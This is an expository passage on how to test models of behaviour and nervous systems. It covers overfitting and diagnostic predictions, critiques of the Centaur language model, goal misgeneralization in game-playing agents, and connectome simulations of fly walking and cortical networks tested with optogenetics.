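2. Predict the behaviour of new people, or behaviour in a new task of a familiar kind, such as a gambling game with three slot machines after fitting to games with two.
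3. Make a *diagnostic prediction*, which concerns a condition chosen because rival mechanisms disagree about what will happen there. The bend in the woodlouse's runway was such a condition.

### What held-out data can catch

Held-out data are useful for detecting *overfitting*, which happens when a model's free parameters match the chance errors in the data. Suppose a quantity's true value is 1 at the first measurement, 2 at the second and so on, but errors turn the first three readings into 1.2, 1.7 and 3.3. A parabola passes exactly through all three, while the best straight line misses each by a little. For the fourth measurement, the parabola predicts 6.0 and the line about 4.2, and the true value is 4. Matching the errors in the first three readings doesn't help predict the fourth, because its error is unrelated to theirs.

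As with the two alternating agents, a wrong mechanism may pass this test because it produces the same regularities in the held-out trials as the right one.

In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) describe a game in which a player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, and the better machine becomes the worse one halfway through. People notice after several trials and switch. The repeater's rule, that the player will choose the same machine again, still predicts most trials correctly. If a player used one machine for the first 53 of 100 trials and the other from then on, the rule would get 98 of the 99 predictions right. It would do equally well on new players who behaved the same way, so the second kind of test wouldn't expose it either.

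The rule looks accurate because it receives the player's real choice after every trial, which corrects its one mistake at once. Researchers can remove this correction by running the model *open-loop*, so that it continues from its own choices instead of the player's. If the rule were set to switch once in 99 trials on average, it would then switch at times unrelated to which machine was paying.

### Whether timing matters

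Philosophers have long disagreed about whether predicting a result supports a theory more than *accommodating* it, which means fitting a result the theorist already had. *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) compares two imaginary scientists. Penny Predictor builds her theory on some of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator sees all the data before building a theory that fits it.

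With the measurements above, Penny would draw a line through three points and find that it passed close to the fourth. Annie could draw a cubic curve through all four. Someone who knew only that both theories fitted should have more confidence in Penny's, because the fourth point could have exposed overfitting in her line, whereas Annie had no point left to test her curve. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. If Annie had penalised her curve for its extra parameters, her theory might be as good as Penny's, or better, since she used more data.

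The economist John Maynard Keynes took the opposing view in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), where he called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". In his view, how well data support a theory depends on the content of the theory and the data, not on when the theory was written down.

The orbit of Mercury supports Keynes's view that data known before a theory was proposed can still be evidence for it. Mercury's point of closest approach to the sun shifts by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory could explain. Astronomers had known of this discrepancy for more than fifty years when Einstein derived it from general relativity in 1915. Physicists still regard it as strong evidence for the theory, because the theory had no free parameter that Einstein could have adjusted to fit it.

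Readers of a modelling paper rarely know everything the authors tried before they settled on their model. Suppose a wrong model has a one in twenty chance of matching a result by luck. If the authors fixed one model before the experiment, a lucky match is unlikely. If they tried twenty independent wrong models afterwards and reported the best, the chance that at least one matched is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64 per cent. A reader with a complete record of the attempts could allow for them, and would learn nothing more from knowing that the prediction came before the experiment. Without that record, a prediction dated before the experiment is the best available evidence that the authors did not search for a match.

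So knowing whether a theory came before the data is useful only to someone who doesn't know everything about how the theory was made. It protects only against lucky fits, not against a rival mechanism that predicts the same result.

### Centaur

Centaur, a language model, is the largest recent attempt to predict human behaviour. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices, and rewrote each person's session as text. The collection, Psych-101, includes gambling games, memory tests and category learning. They then *fine-tuned* Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B, which means they continued its training on this text. They left Llama's own weights unchanged and trained added weights equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number. They computed the training error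 only on the words that recorded a person's response, so the model learned to predict choices rather than the experimenters' instructions.

Binz and colleagues trained on 90 per cent of the people in each experiment and tested on the rest. They scored each model by its average *negative log-likelihood*, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the choice the person actually made. A lower score is better. Converting the scores back into typical probabilities makes them easier to read:

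| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Gambling game with a third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | None available |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments for which the researchers had such a model. It also predicted behaviour well when a new cover story replaced spaceships looking for treasure with magic carpets, and in six other unfamiliar tasks, including moral decisions and economic games. These are successes at prediction, and most models in psychology cannot attempt such a range of tasks.

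Some of the comparisons overstate Centaur's advantage. The specialised model in the third row did about as well as guessing among three options, which gives a probability of 33 per cent, so beating it means little. Namazova and colleagues point out that the specialised models were also at a disadvantage because psychologists usually fit them to each person separately, but here they had to predict new people with parameters fitted to others. Centaur could use what each new person had done so far. Suppose half the players press the left button nine times in ten and the other half press the right one nine times in ten. A model with the same parameters for everybody gives each choice a probability of 50 per cent. A model that adjusts to each player's earlier choices soon reaches a typical probability of 72 per cent, without any information about why people have a preference. The gap between these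 two models is larger than Centaur's average lead.

Binz and colleagues say Centaur can predict and simulate behaviour "in any experiment expressible in natural language". They also found that its internal activity predicted brain scans better than Llama's did, though in one of the two data sets the average correlation rose by only 0.007. They stop short of saying that Centaur shows how people think, and end by saying that future research should translate it into a unified theory of human cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) nevertheless interprets them as treating the match in behaviour as a sign that the model and the mind share some of their mechanisms. The tests above could not support that claim, because nobody chose the new tasks to distinguish between mechanisms.

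### What the critics tried

Several groups suspected that Centaur had learned a shortcut. Many people tend to repeat their previous choice or to alternate, so a model can use their earlier choices to predict the next one without understanding the task. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could outperform the specialised models even when the text it was given described no task. When they removed the record of past choices in other tasks, Centaur did worse than those models.

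In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and changed the text in three ways. They removed the instructions, kept only the sequence of choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced, and on two of the four when only the choices remained. It did significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so it was using some of what had been removed. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

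The order to answer J is a weaker test than it looks, because Centaur is meant to predict what a person did, and the text still included that person's real choices. If someone has pressed other keys dozens of times after being told to press J, a reader who understood the text perfectly would also predict that the person would keep ignoring the order. Removing the instructions has a similar weakness, because the rest of the text often explains the task. In one example, it describes a tree, records that the player rejected it, and states how many points planting it would have earned. The result with only the choices left is more informative, since nothing in that text describes the task.

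Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Centaur's authors did not respond to its questions about these findings. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who was involved in neither study, told Live Science that the broader programme was "not refuted", because the critics had tested only four tasks. But he thought they had shifted the burden of proof.

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues looked for behaviour that no person could produce. Kritik Bakış's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a repost of a news story from *Science*, reports that Centaur recalled up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, while people commonly recall about seven. Bowers also said that it could be prompted to respond within one millisecond. Response time is a strange thing to test in a model that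 only writes text, but the digit recall is good evidence. Psych-101 includes experiments on remembering digits, so Centaur's training data showed how people perform, but it apparently did not learn that their memory has a limit. A language model can copy a long list because the whole list is still in its input.

Testing a model on conditions it was not fitted to is a simple way to distinguish between possible mechanisms. For example, a mechanism that stores a few items and one that can look back at the list may both fit people's answers to short lists, but they predict different answers to long ones. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues complain that nobody had put the Centaur model through severe tests of this kind, and add that even if it had passed, successful prediction would not amount to explanation.

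Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur open-loop, meaning that it played by itself. In the game where the better slot machine changes halfway through, they used choices simulated with a simple learning model. Centaur predicted these choices better than Llama did, but it adapted less well when run open-loop, and in some runs it never switched. They also gave it the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people have to discover a sorting rule and notice when it changes. Centaur had not been trained on this test and made many more errors than people do.

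Namazova and colleagues' third task was the *horizon task*, and their results conflicted with those of Binz and colleagues, who had also run Centaur open-loop. In this task, the experimenter dictates the first four choices between two slot machines, and the player then has either one free choice or six. People with six choices left explore more, because they have time to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur earned about as many points as people (54.12 on average, against 52.78) and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues found that its choices did not show the effect of having one or six left. Both results may be correct, since Centaur could match people's average score even if its choices depended on the wrong things. But the task is designed to measure the difference between one choice and six, so the second result is better evidence of whether Centaur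 explores for the reason people do.

### A good overall score can hide the failure that matters

Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that a model can fit an experiment's data closely overall and still fail on the contrast the experiment was built to measure. This can happen because psychologists design experiments to decide between hypotheses, and some conditions matter far more than others for that decision.

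In the horizon task, such a failure may barely change a model's average fit. With equal numbers of short and long games, only two of the seven free choices in each pair of games are first free choices, where the comparison between horizons is cleanest. Suppose people try the less familiar machine 60 per cent of the time when they have six choices left and 45 per cent when they have one, while a model predicts 52.5 per cent in both cases. The model misses the effect completely, but if its probabilities are right for all the other choices, its average negative log-likelihood rises by only 0.003. Centaur's average lead over the specialised models was 0.13, about forty times as much.

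Shah and colleagues recommend designing the evaluation around these contrasts and comparing several models on them. They also think a claim is stronger when a model explains a broad set of related results, and mention Centaur as an example of breadth. Breadth makes a lucky match less likely, but it gives less protection against a shortcut that works nearly everywhere. Relying on people's tendency to repeat their last choice may be one such shortcut.

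### Smaller models, and an answer to the critics

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, asked how large such a model has to be and what information it uses. They trained fourteen language models, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101. Size hardly affected performance on new people in familiar experiments. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur if it had enough added weights.

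New experiments gave a different picture. Oh and Gobet compared eight of the models on 18 experiments from outside the training collection:

| | Familiar experiments | New experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight fine-tuned models | 0.509 | 0.788 |
| Worst of the eight fine-tuned models | 0.537 | 1.033 |
| Best model without fine-tuning | 0.647 | 0.869 |

All fourteen fine-tuned models had lower negative log-likelihoods, meaning better predictions, than the best ordinary language model on familiar experiments, but only three did on new experiments. Someone who had tested the models only on new people in familiar experiments would have thought them nearly interchangeable and overestimated most of them.

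To test the idea of a short cut, Oh and Gobet removed information in stages from the text of 27 experiments. They measured how much of the model's advantage over guessing remained:

$$R = \frac{\ln k - \mathrm{NLL}_{\text{altered}}}{\ln k - \mathrm{NLL}_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of options, $\ln k$ is the score for guessing, and NLL is the negative log-likelihood. $R$ was 0.84 without the instructions. It fell to −0.12 when the researchers also replaced the details of what people saw and earned with vague phrases such as "a shape" and "some points", and to −0.26 when they left only the past choices and a minimal statement of the options. They concluded that the models rely mainly on what the participants saw and were told, and that the short cut cannot explain the models' performance.

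This answers much of the criticism, since it covers far more tasks than the four in each earlier study. It also explains why removing the instructions did so little damage. But the negative values suggest that part of the fall may come from unfamiliar text rather than missing information. With two options, a model without any information can always match the guessing score of 0.69 by giving each option 50 per cent. A model that does worse must be putting too much probability on the wrong options, perhaps because text full of vague phrases is unlike its training data. Training a fresh copy on the altered text would separate the two effects.

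Oh and Gobet also changed the order of past trials. The fine-tuned models' predictions hardly changed in a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects and each trial is independent. The predictions did change, as they should, in a task where each offer depends on the previous answer.

Even so, Oh and Gobet write that their models "commit to no mechanism" and explain nothing about how a person produces a choice. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) had similarly argued that Centaur could probably model any data with some statistical regularity, human or not. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted human players in economic games with 64 per cent accuracy and an artificial player with 35 per cent. People in the original study were also better at predicting human players. But Centaur had already been trained on data from people, so this result doesn't show what else it could have fitted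 with different training.

One successor, *Cross-Centaur* (2026), tries to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another, which is harder. Repeating the last button is less useful here, because the model must carry something about the person from one task to the next. This may be difficult, because Eckstein and colleagues found that people's learning rates often don't carry over between tasks. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) tests on three tasks whether training on human choices is enough to reproduce the process behind them.

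### Orbits without gravity

The planetary network described at the start, which Vafa and colleagues trained on simulated orbits, passed the test on held-out data almost perfectly and still gave nonsensical formulas for gravity. Their method for finding this out can be used on other networks:

1. Choose the mechanism in question and list the quantities it depends on. For Newton's law of gravity, these are the masses of the two bodies and the distance between them.
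2. Make a small set of examples of a new task whose answers follow from those quantities, such as calculating the force on a planet.
3. Train the network briefly on the examples, then see how it answers in cases it has not met.

If the network already represents the right quantities, it should need only a few examples to learn the new task, and should extend them as Newton's law does. If it has been predicting orbits in some other way, it has to form a new rule, and the rule may vary with the examples, as it did here. The result doesn't prove that no trace of Newton's law was present, since longer training might have uncovered one, but the network was evidently not using the law in a form it could apply to forces.

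A change to the solar system itself would also distinguish a model that continues the curve of an orbit from one that calculates the pull from the sun's mass. The two would make the same predictions for every orbit until the sun changed. If the sun suddenly lost half its mass, the first model would predict that a planet on a circular orbit makes another lap of the same circle, while the second would predict that the planet leaves and never comes back. The planet would escape because the speed of a circular orbit, $\sqrt{GM/r}$, where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ the sun's original mass and $r$ the distance, equals the speed needed to escape from a sun of mass $M/2$, $\sqrt{2G(M/2)/r}$.

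The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* concludes from this study that AI models can predict but have not yet learned to explain. One network's failure cannot support such a broad conclusion, especially since one of the networks in *From Kepler to Newton* did develop a representation of forces.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The computer generated many different levels but always put the coin at the right-hand end. The agent could complete levels it had never seen, so by the usual standard it had learned the game and seemed to be looking for the coin.

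The researchers then moved the coin. The agent often ran past it to the end of the level, where the coin had been during training. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, so testing the agent on more levels of the same kind could not have shown which it had learned. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere in a few per cent of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often.

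A DeepMind group led by Rohin Shah later described the same problem in another system. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it had trained alongside an expert that knew the order. When the group replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed it and received penalties.

A trained agent may not learn a single goal. Langosco and colleagues had also trained an agent to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the inside of a network of this kind and found that it pursued different goals in different situations. They also identified eleven channels, or groups of units, that tracked the cheese, and could partly control where the agent went by changing the activity of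 those channels. Moving the cheese had already shown that "seeks the cheese" did not fully describe the agent's behaviour, and these results showed that "goes to the corner" didn't either.

### Writing a diagnostic prediction in advance

The game with two slot machines can show how to prepare such a prediction. One hypothesis is that people learn from payouts, as in the learning model described earlier, and the other is that they repeat their last choice with some fixed probability.

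1. State both hypotheses as models that can produce numbers, and give the rival its best chance by fitting it to the same earlier data.
2. Look for a condition in which they disagree for every parameter value that fits those data, and not just for the best ones.
3. Choose the measurement, and say how the model's output corresponds to it. Say also whether the model will run on its own or see people's real choices.
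4. Simulate the planned number of people to see how much the result could vary by chance.
5. Write down which results would favour each hypothesis and which would count against both.
6. Freeze the parameters and the code, and deposit everything somewhere that records the date.

Suppose the experimenter makes everyone play machine 1 ten times, and it pays 1 point each time. Everyone then has to keep playing it, but it now pays only half of the people. Finally, everyone chooses freely. The repeater predicts no difference between the groups, whatever its fixed probability, because everyone's last choice was machine 1. The learner predicts that fewer people will choose machine 1 in the group that stopped getting points.

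How many fewer depends on the learning rate $\alpha$. If both machines start with a value of 0.5 and the choice parameter $\beta$ is 2.5, the learner predicts these differences in the share of people choosing machine 1:

| Extra plays | Fast learner, $\alpha = 0.5$ | Slow learner, $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53 points | 20 points |
| 20 | 55 points | 50 points |

Four extra plays would be too few, because a small difference could mean either that people repeat themselves or that they learn slowly. With twenty, both kinds of learner should show a large difference. With 100 people in each group, chance typically shifts the result by about 6 points. The experimenter could state in advance that a difference of more than 30 points in the predicted direction will favour learning, and that a difference of less than 15 in either direction will favour repetition. A difference of 15 to 30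 in the predicted direction will be inconclusive, and one of more than 15 in the opposite direction will count against both explanations.

A result of 52 points would refute the repeater, but it would not rule out other models. People might go only by the last outcome, staying with a machine that has just paid and leaving one that has not. To separate this rule from learning, the experimenter can add a third group that has the twenty unpaid plays and then a paid one. If people go by the last outcome, nearly all of this group should stay with machine 1. The fast learner predicts that half will stay, and the slow learner about a third. The experimenter has to add the group and record these predictions before anybody plays.

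## Experiments on the real system

In an *intervention*, the experimenter changes part of the target system, for example by silencing or stimulating a neuron, and observes what follows. Biologists often do this in flies, worms and mice with *optogenetics*. They breed animals in which chosen neurons carry a light-sensitive protein, then use light to switch those neurons on or off, depending on the protein.

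Suppose recordings show that neurons X and Y always fire together. At least four arrangements would produce this, and silencing each neuron in turn tells them apart:

| Arrangement | Silence X | Silence Y |
|---|---|---|
| X drives Y | Y stops | X carries on |
| Y drives X | Y carries on | X stops |
| Each keeps the other going | Y stops | X stops |
| A third neuron drives both | Y carries on | X carries on |

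Longer recordings may not show whether neuron X drives neuron Y. Even if X always fires slightly before Y, an unrecorded neuron could be driving both and reaching X sooner. In an ordinary recording, X falls silent only when whatever drives it falls silent, which may silence Y too. An experimenter can break this link by using light to silence X whatever the rest of the brain is doing.

### What switching a part on or off can show

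In a *sufficiency* test, researchers switch a part on and check whether the behaviour appears, while in a *necessity* test they switch it off and check whether the behaviour disappears.

Whether activating a neuron is sufficient to produce a behaviour depends on what else is present. *Moonwalker* descending neurons (MDNs) make a fly walk backwards when light activates them, even if the fly has no head. The circuits in the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, are therefore enough to convert the MDNs' signal into backward steps. Another descending neuron, P9, makes an intact fly walk forwards and turn. *Neural circuit mechanisms underlying context-specific halting in Drosophila* reports that headless flies do not make this turn. The turn apparently requires the brain, where P9 recruits other descending neurons that help the fly to turn.

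A part that is sufficient for a behaviour may also do no more than switch it on. Turning a car's key starts the engine, but the key doesn't explain how the engine works. A part can be necessary for a behaviour without doing anything specific to it. In Jonas and Kording's chip, many of the transistors needed to run Donkey Kong were also needed for the other two games.

The two tests are more informative together. Fly larvae crawl by waves of muscle contraction, with a pause between waves. *Synchronous multi-segmental activity between metachronal waves controls locomotion speed in Drosophila larvae* traced the contraction of certain side muscles during this pause to two types of inhibitory neuron, A31c and A26f. Both types are sufficient and necessary for the contraction, and they set the larva's speed by changing the length of the pause. They are therefore part of the mechanism, though the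 experiments don't show what activates them at the right moment.

### A walking circuit found in a wiring diagram

The digital sphinx relied on a decoder trained until a fly body walked. Two of the laboratories that built it, led by Bingni Brunton and John Tuthill, also simulated the fly's own nerve cord without training anything. When Tuthill suggested this, Brunton told him it was "a terrible idea" that was "never going to work", according to The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* (2026).

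Pugliese, Chou and colleagues, in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, simulated 4,604 neurons that control the front legs: 1,318 descending neurons, 144 motor neurons of the legs and 3,142 neurons that connect to those motor neurons. Each neuron's firing rate $r_i$ follows

$$\tau_i\frac{dr_i}{dt} = \left[r_i^{\max}\tanh\!\left(\frac{a_i}{r_i^{\max}}\Big(I_i + b\sum_j w_{ij}r_j - \theta_i\Big)\right)\right]_+ - r_i$$

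The sum is the input from other neurons. Each $w_{ij}$ is a synapse count from the connectome, made positive or negative depending on the chemical the sending neuron probably releases. $I_i$ is input from the experimenter, and $b$ is the same constant for every neuron. The bracket with the plus sign turns negative values into zero, because a neuron can't fire at a negative rate.

Each neuron also has four unmeasured properties: a threshold $\theta_i$, a gain $a_i$ that sets how steeply it responds, a maximum rate $r_i^{\max}$ and a time constant $\tau_i$ that sets how quickly it reacts. That makes 18,416 unknown numbers. Pugliese and colleagues ran the simulation many times, each time drawing these numbers at random from biologically plausible ranges. A result that appears in nearly every run can't depend on a lucky choice of values.

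They then gave 933 excitatory descending neurons a steady input, one at a time, and scored the activity of the leg motor neurons from 0 (no rhythm) to 1 (a perfectly regular rhythm), averaging over 16 runs for each descending neuron. For 184 of the descending neurons, the simulation gave no usable activity in any run, and another 455 scored zero. Only 37 scored above 0.5.

The 37 included DNg100, which biologists already knew as a command neuron for walking. Stimulating it makes even a headless fly walk. To find out which of the thousands of simulated neurons produced the rhythm, the researchers silenced one at random, favouring the less active ones. They removed the neuron permanently if the score stayed above 0.5 and restored it if the score fell below. They repeated this until they could remove no more neurons. In 636 of 1,024 runs, this left the same three neurons: two excitatory ones,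 E1 and E2, and an inhibitory one, I1.

DNg100 excites E1, E1 excites E2, E2 excites I1, and I1 inhibits both E1 and E2. Once E1 and E2 stop firing, E2 no longer excites I1, so the inhibition ends and DNg100 can start the next cycle.

A simplified version shows why the chain needs its middle member. Keep only the connections from E1 to E2, from E2 to I1 and from I1 back to E1, as Pugliese and colleagues did in one test, and treat the neurons as linear. If $g^3$ is the product of the three strengths and all three neurons share the time constant $\tau$, small disturbances grow or shrink at the rate

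$$\frac{g/2 - 1}{\tau}$$

while oscillating with a frequency of $\sqrt{3}\,g/4\pi\tau$. When $g$ is above 2, the rhythm grows until the neurons' limits hold it steady. At $g = 2$ and $\tau = 20$ milliseconds it repeats about 14 times a second. With one excitatory and one inhibitory neuron and no self-excitation, the rate would be $-1/\tau$ however strong the connections were, so any rhythm would die out. The second excitatory neuron adds the delay that keeps it going.

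The simulated rhythm roughly matched the 7 to 15 steps a second of walking flies. This match is weaker evidence than it seems because the frequency depends on $\tau$, and the researchers chose the range of $\tau$, though they based it partly on measurements of fly neurons. The experiments on flies therefore matter more.

### What the flies confirmed

The screen had also identified DNb08, a type of neuron whose function nobody had studied. All four of these neurons, two on each side, had high scores. When Pugliese and colleagues stimulated them with light in ten headless flies, the front and middle legs waved rhythmically, as an insect's legs do when it is searching for a foothold, but the flies did not walk. The legs moved this way more reliably when the researchers removed the ball under the flies' feet.

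In simulations, a stronger input to DNg100 had produced a faster rhythm. In seven headless flies, brighter light also produced faster stepping. The increase was statistically clear from the lowest of three light intensities to both the middle and the highest, but not from the middle to the highest.

These results are better evidence about a nervous system than any lifelike walk produced by imitation, because nobody had adjusted the network to make the legs move. The simulation could easily have produced no rhythm, and for most descending neurons it produced none. The rhythm also appeared in simulated leg motor neurons, which correspond to real cells attached to known muscles, so no trained decoder could have created it. Most importantly, the model predicted what would happen when a particular cell was stimulated, and an experimenter could then test this by stimulating that cell.

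The score for DNb08 would be more convincing if low-scoring neurons had also been tested and had failed to make the legs wave. The researchers report stimulating only two types of neuron in flies, both with high scores. If a fifth of all descending neurons made a headless fly wave its legs, a model that picked a neuron at random would have had a one in five chance of the same success. Stimulating a dozen neurons that scored zero would show how often the legs wave even when the model gives no reason to expect it.

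The experiments also support the full simulation more than they support the three-neuron circuit. When the model is reduced to E1, E2 and I1, it still oscillates, but a stronger input no longer speeds up the rhythm. The effect that the model predicted and the brighter light confirmed therefore depends on neurons that the pruning removed. Pruning looks for the smallest network that still has a rhythm, and Pugliese and colleagues point out that the mathematical minimum, for neurons that do not excite themselves, is two excitatory neurons and one inhibitory one. Pruning was therefore likely to end with a circuit like this, which makes the identity of the cells more informative than their number.

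The simulations mostly agree on that point. The connectome came from a male fly. When the researchers repeated the work with a second connectome, from a female, 70 per cent of pruning runs ended with four neurons: E1 and E2 again, a different inhibitory neuron and a third excitatory one. Pruning the network under DNb08 most often gave a five-neuron circuit that also included E1 and E2. The three-neuron circuit exists in the wiring for all six legs of both flies. Random errors of up to 10 per cent in the synapse counts, about the uncertainty in such data, did not disrupt the rhythm. But these errors never added or removed a connection, so the test does not show how such changes would affect the rhythm.

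The simulation reproduced only part of walking. With DNg100 active on both sides, opposing muscles within a leg alternated, much as they do in other insects, but the timing between the left and right legs was inconsistent. Several important muscles were inactive or had no rhythm, including the main ones that bend the leg's lower joint. Pugliese and colleagues suggest that their results may have been so robust because they counted any rhythm in the motor neurons as a success.

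E1 and E2 have been shown to be necessary only in the model. Silencing either in the full simulation abolished the rhythm, and the researchers predicted that silencing them would do the same in flies whose DNg100 neurons are active. To test this, they needed new genetic lines that label those cells and few others. Such experiments are possible in the same part of the fly. Syed and colleagues, in *Inhibitory circuits control leg movements during Drosophila grooming*, activated and silenced two large groups of inhibitory leg neurons, 13A and 13B, but neither group includes E1 or E2. The first evidence to look for on whether the walking circuit is real is an experiment that silences those two cells in flies.

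### Another search for the same circuit

In *Central versus peripheral neural control of a coordinated walking pattern in Drosophila*, Salil Bidaye's group at the Max Planck Florida Institute for Neuroscience wanted to separate the rhythm that the nerve cord makes by itself from the rhythmic signals that moving legs send back to it. They filmed headless flies on ordinary ground, on a slippery surface, hanging in the air, and with their legs cut off halfway along the femur. Stimulating DNg100, MDN or DNg97 (also called oDN1, the neuron that Eon used for forward speed) produced walking movements in every condition, including in the stumps of the amputated flies.

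When the researchers reduced feedback from the legs, each leg's own rhythm emerged, which suggests that every leg has its own generator. This supports a basic assumption of the simulated nerve cord, which produced a rhythm without any feedback from legs. The experiments also show a limitation of the simulation, since it omits the leg signals that help a real fly coordinate its steps and slow down.

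The group then searched the connectome for neurons that receive signals from the descending neurons for forward walking, backward walking and stopping. The Transmitter reports that they found a network of five neurons, repeated for each leg. One of the five is also in Pugliese and colleagues' three-neuron circuit, and two are in their circuit for DNb08. The new network also sends signals through neurons that cross the midline and inhibit the circuit on the other side. This could explain why left and right legs alternate, which the simulation could not explain.

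The probability that the two groups would share a neuron by chance depends on how many candidates they had. If one group had picked three neurons at random from the 3,142 that connect to the front legs' motor neurons, and the other had picked five, they would have shared a neuron about once in 200 attempts. But both groups looked for cells between walking commands and leg muscles. If that left only 100 candidates, they would share a neuron by chance about 14 per cent of the time. Both groups also relied on wiring diagrams, and neither had shown that the fly needs the shared neuron to walk.

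The differences may come from the methods. Bidaye said that the missing coordination in the simulation "tells us that it's not the whole story". Ronald Calabrese, a biologist at Emory University who worked on neither study, pointed out that Bidaye's group may have missed parts of the circuit too, because it followed only direct connections from the descending neurons.

### Networks fitted to the cortex

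Pugliese and colleagues avoided fitting. Many researchers can't, because there is no complete wiring diagram for the animal they study. They instead train a recurrent network to reproduce recordings. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues asked whether networks trained only on undisturbed activity could predict what happens when light disturbs the real neurons.

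The researchers began with two artificial circuits whose workings they knew. Each had 500 neurons, half in area A and half in area B. Signals went only from A to B in one circuit and both ways in the other. The researchers built the circuits so that every neuron had almost the same average activity in both. After a stimulus, the two areas either became active together (a "hit") or stayed quiet, and about half the trials were hits. Silencing B reveals the difference between the circuits, because it can affect A only if B sends signals back.

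For each circuit, they trained two kinds of network on 1,000 trials and kept another 1,000 for testing. In the generic kind, any unit could connect to any other, with a positive or negative strength. The other kind had four constraints taken from biology:

- Each neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them, a rule known as Dale's law.
- Inhibitory neurons connect only within their own area.
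- Connections between areas are sparser than connections within them.
- Neurons send pulses instead of smoothly varying signals.

Neither kind of network was given information about whether B sent signals back to A. The figures below measure how far each network's activity in area A was from the true circuit's, so lower is better. "Light" means the researchers simulated the effect of light on B, which was not part of any network's training. The lower rows show the constrained network with one constraint removed.

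| Network | One-way circuit, no light | One-way circuit, light | Two-way circuit, no light | Two-way circuit, light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.16 | 1.15 | 0.17 | 1.22 |
| All four constraints | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Without Dale's law | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 2.21 |
| Without local inhibition | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 1.19 |
| Without sparse connections | 0.20 | 1.37 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
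| Without pulses | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

The generic networks did slightly better than the constrained ones on undisturbed trials, so anyone choosing between them by held-out data would have picked the generic networks. But they predicted the effects of the light badly. When the researchers silenced B, every trial in the generic network became a hit, whereas the true hit rate did not change in the one-way circuit and changed by 3 percentage points in the other. Over all conditions, the generic networks' predictions of the change in hit rate were off by an average of 48.5 points, compared with 7 for the constrained networks.

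Dale's law and local inhibition made most of the difference. (The figure of 1.37 without sparse connections varied too much between training runs to mean much.) These two constraints matter because researchers usually silence an area by using light to *activate* its inhibitory neurons. If one of those neurons in a generic network has excitatory connections, or connections that reach into A, the simulated light will immediately push A in the wrong direction. Training on the undisturbed recordings did not strongly discourage such connections.

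So the helpful constraints were those that described how the light affects the neurons it hits. The constrained networks' success is good evidence for including such facts in a model, but it doesn't show that training found the right connections in other respects. Sourmpis and colleagues say that their method could not recover individual synapses. The fitted networks differed only subtly depending on whether B sent signals back to A, and they also needed the sparse connections and the pulses to see the difference.

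They repeated the test with recordings from mice that had learned to lick a spout if they felt a touch on one whisker. A sound one second after the touch signalled that they could lick. The researchers fitted networks of 1,500 neurons to jaw movements and recordings from six areas of the cortex. They then tested the networks against other sessions, in which experimenters had silenced one area at a time, during the touch, the delay or the response, and counted how often the mouse still licked.

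The generic networks again matched the undisturbed recordings more closely but predicted the effect of the light less accurately. Their predicted changes in licking were wrong by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 16 for the constrained networks. The improvement is much smaller than in the artificial circuits, and an error of 16 points is still large. The constrained networks predicted the effects well for three of the six areas and underestimated them for the other three. A rule that always predicts no change would be a useful baseline for these errors, because silencing an area at an unimportant moment may do very little.

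### Feeding, grooming and vision

Two other models built from fly connectomes have a track record of predictions. One is the brain simulation by Shiu and colleagues (2024), which Eon later gave a body. Simulated sugar activated neurons known to help extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reports that silencing those neurons in living flies blocked this response to sugar. E1 and E2 had not yet undergone this test of necessity when Pugliese and colleagues described them. In the same simulation, activating touch neurons of the antennae also activated a small group of neurons in the circuit for cleaning the antennae. Other biologists had already worked out that circuit, so this result shows that the model agrees with earlier work, while the feeding experiments also tested the neurons' role in living flies.

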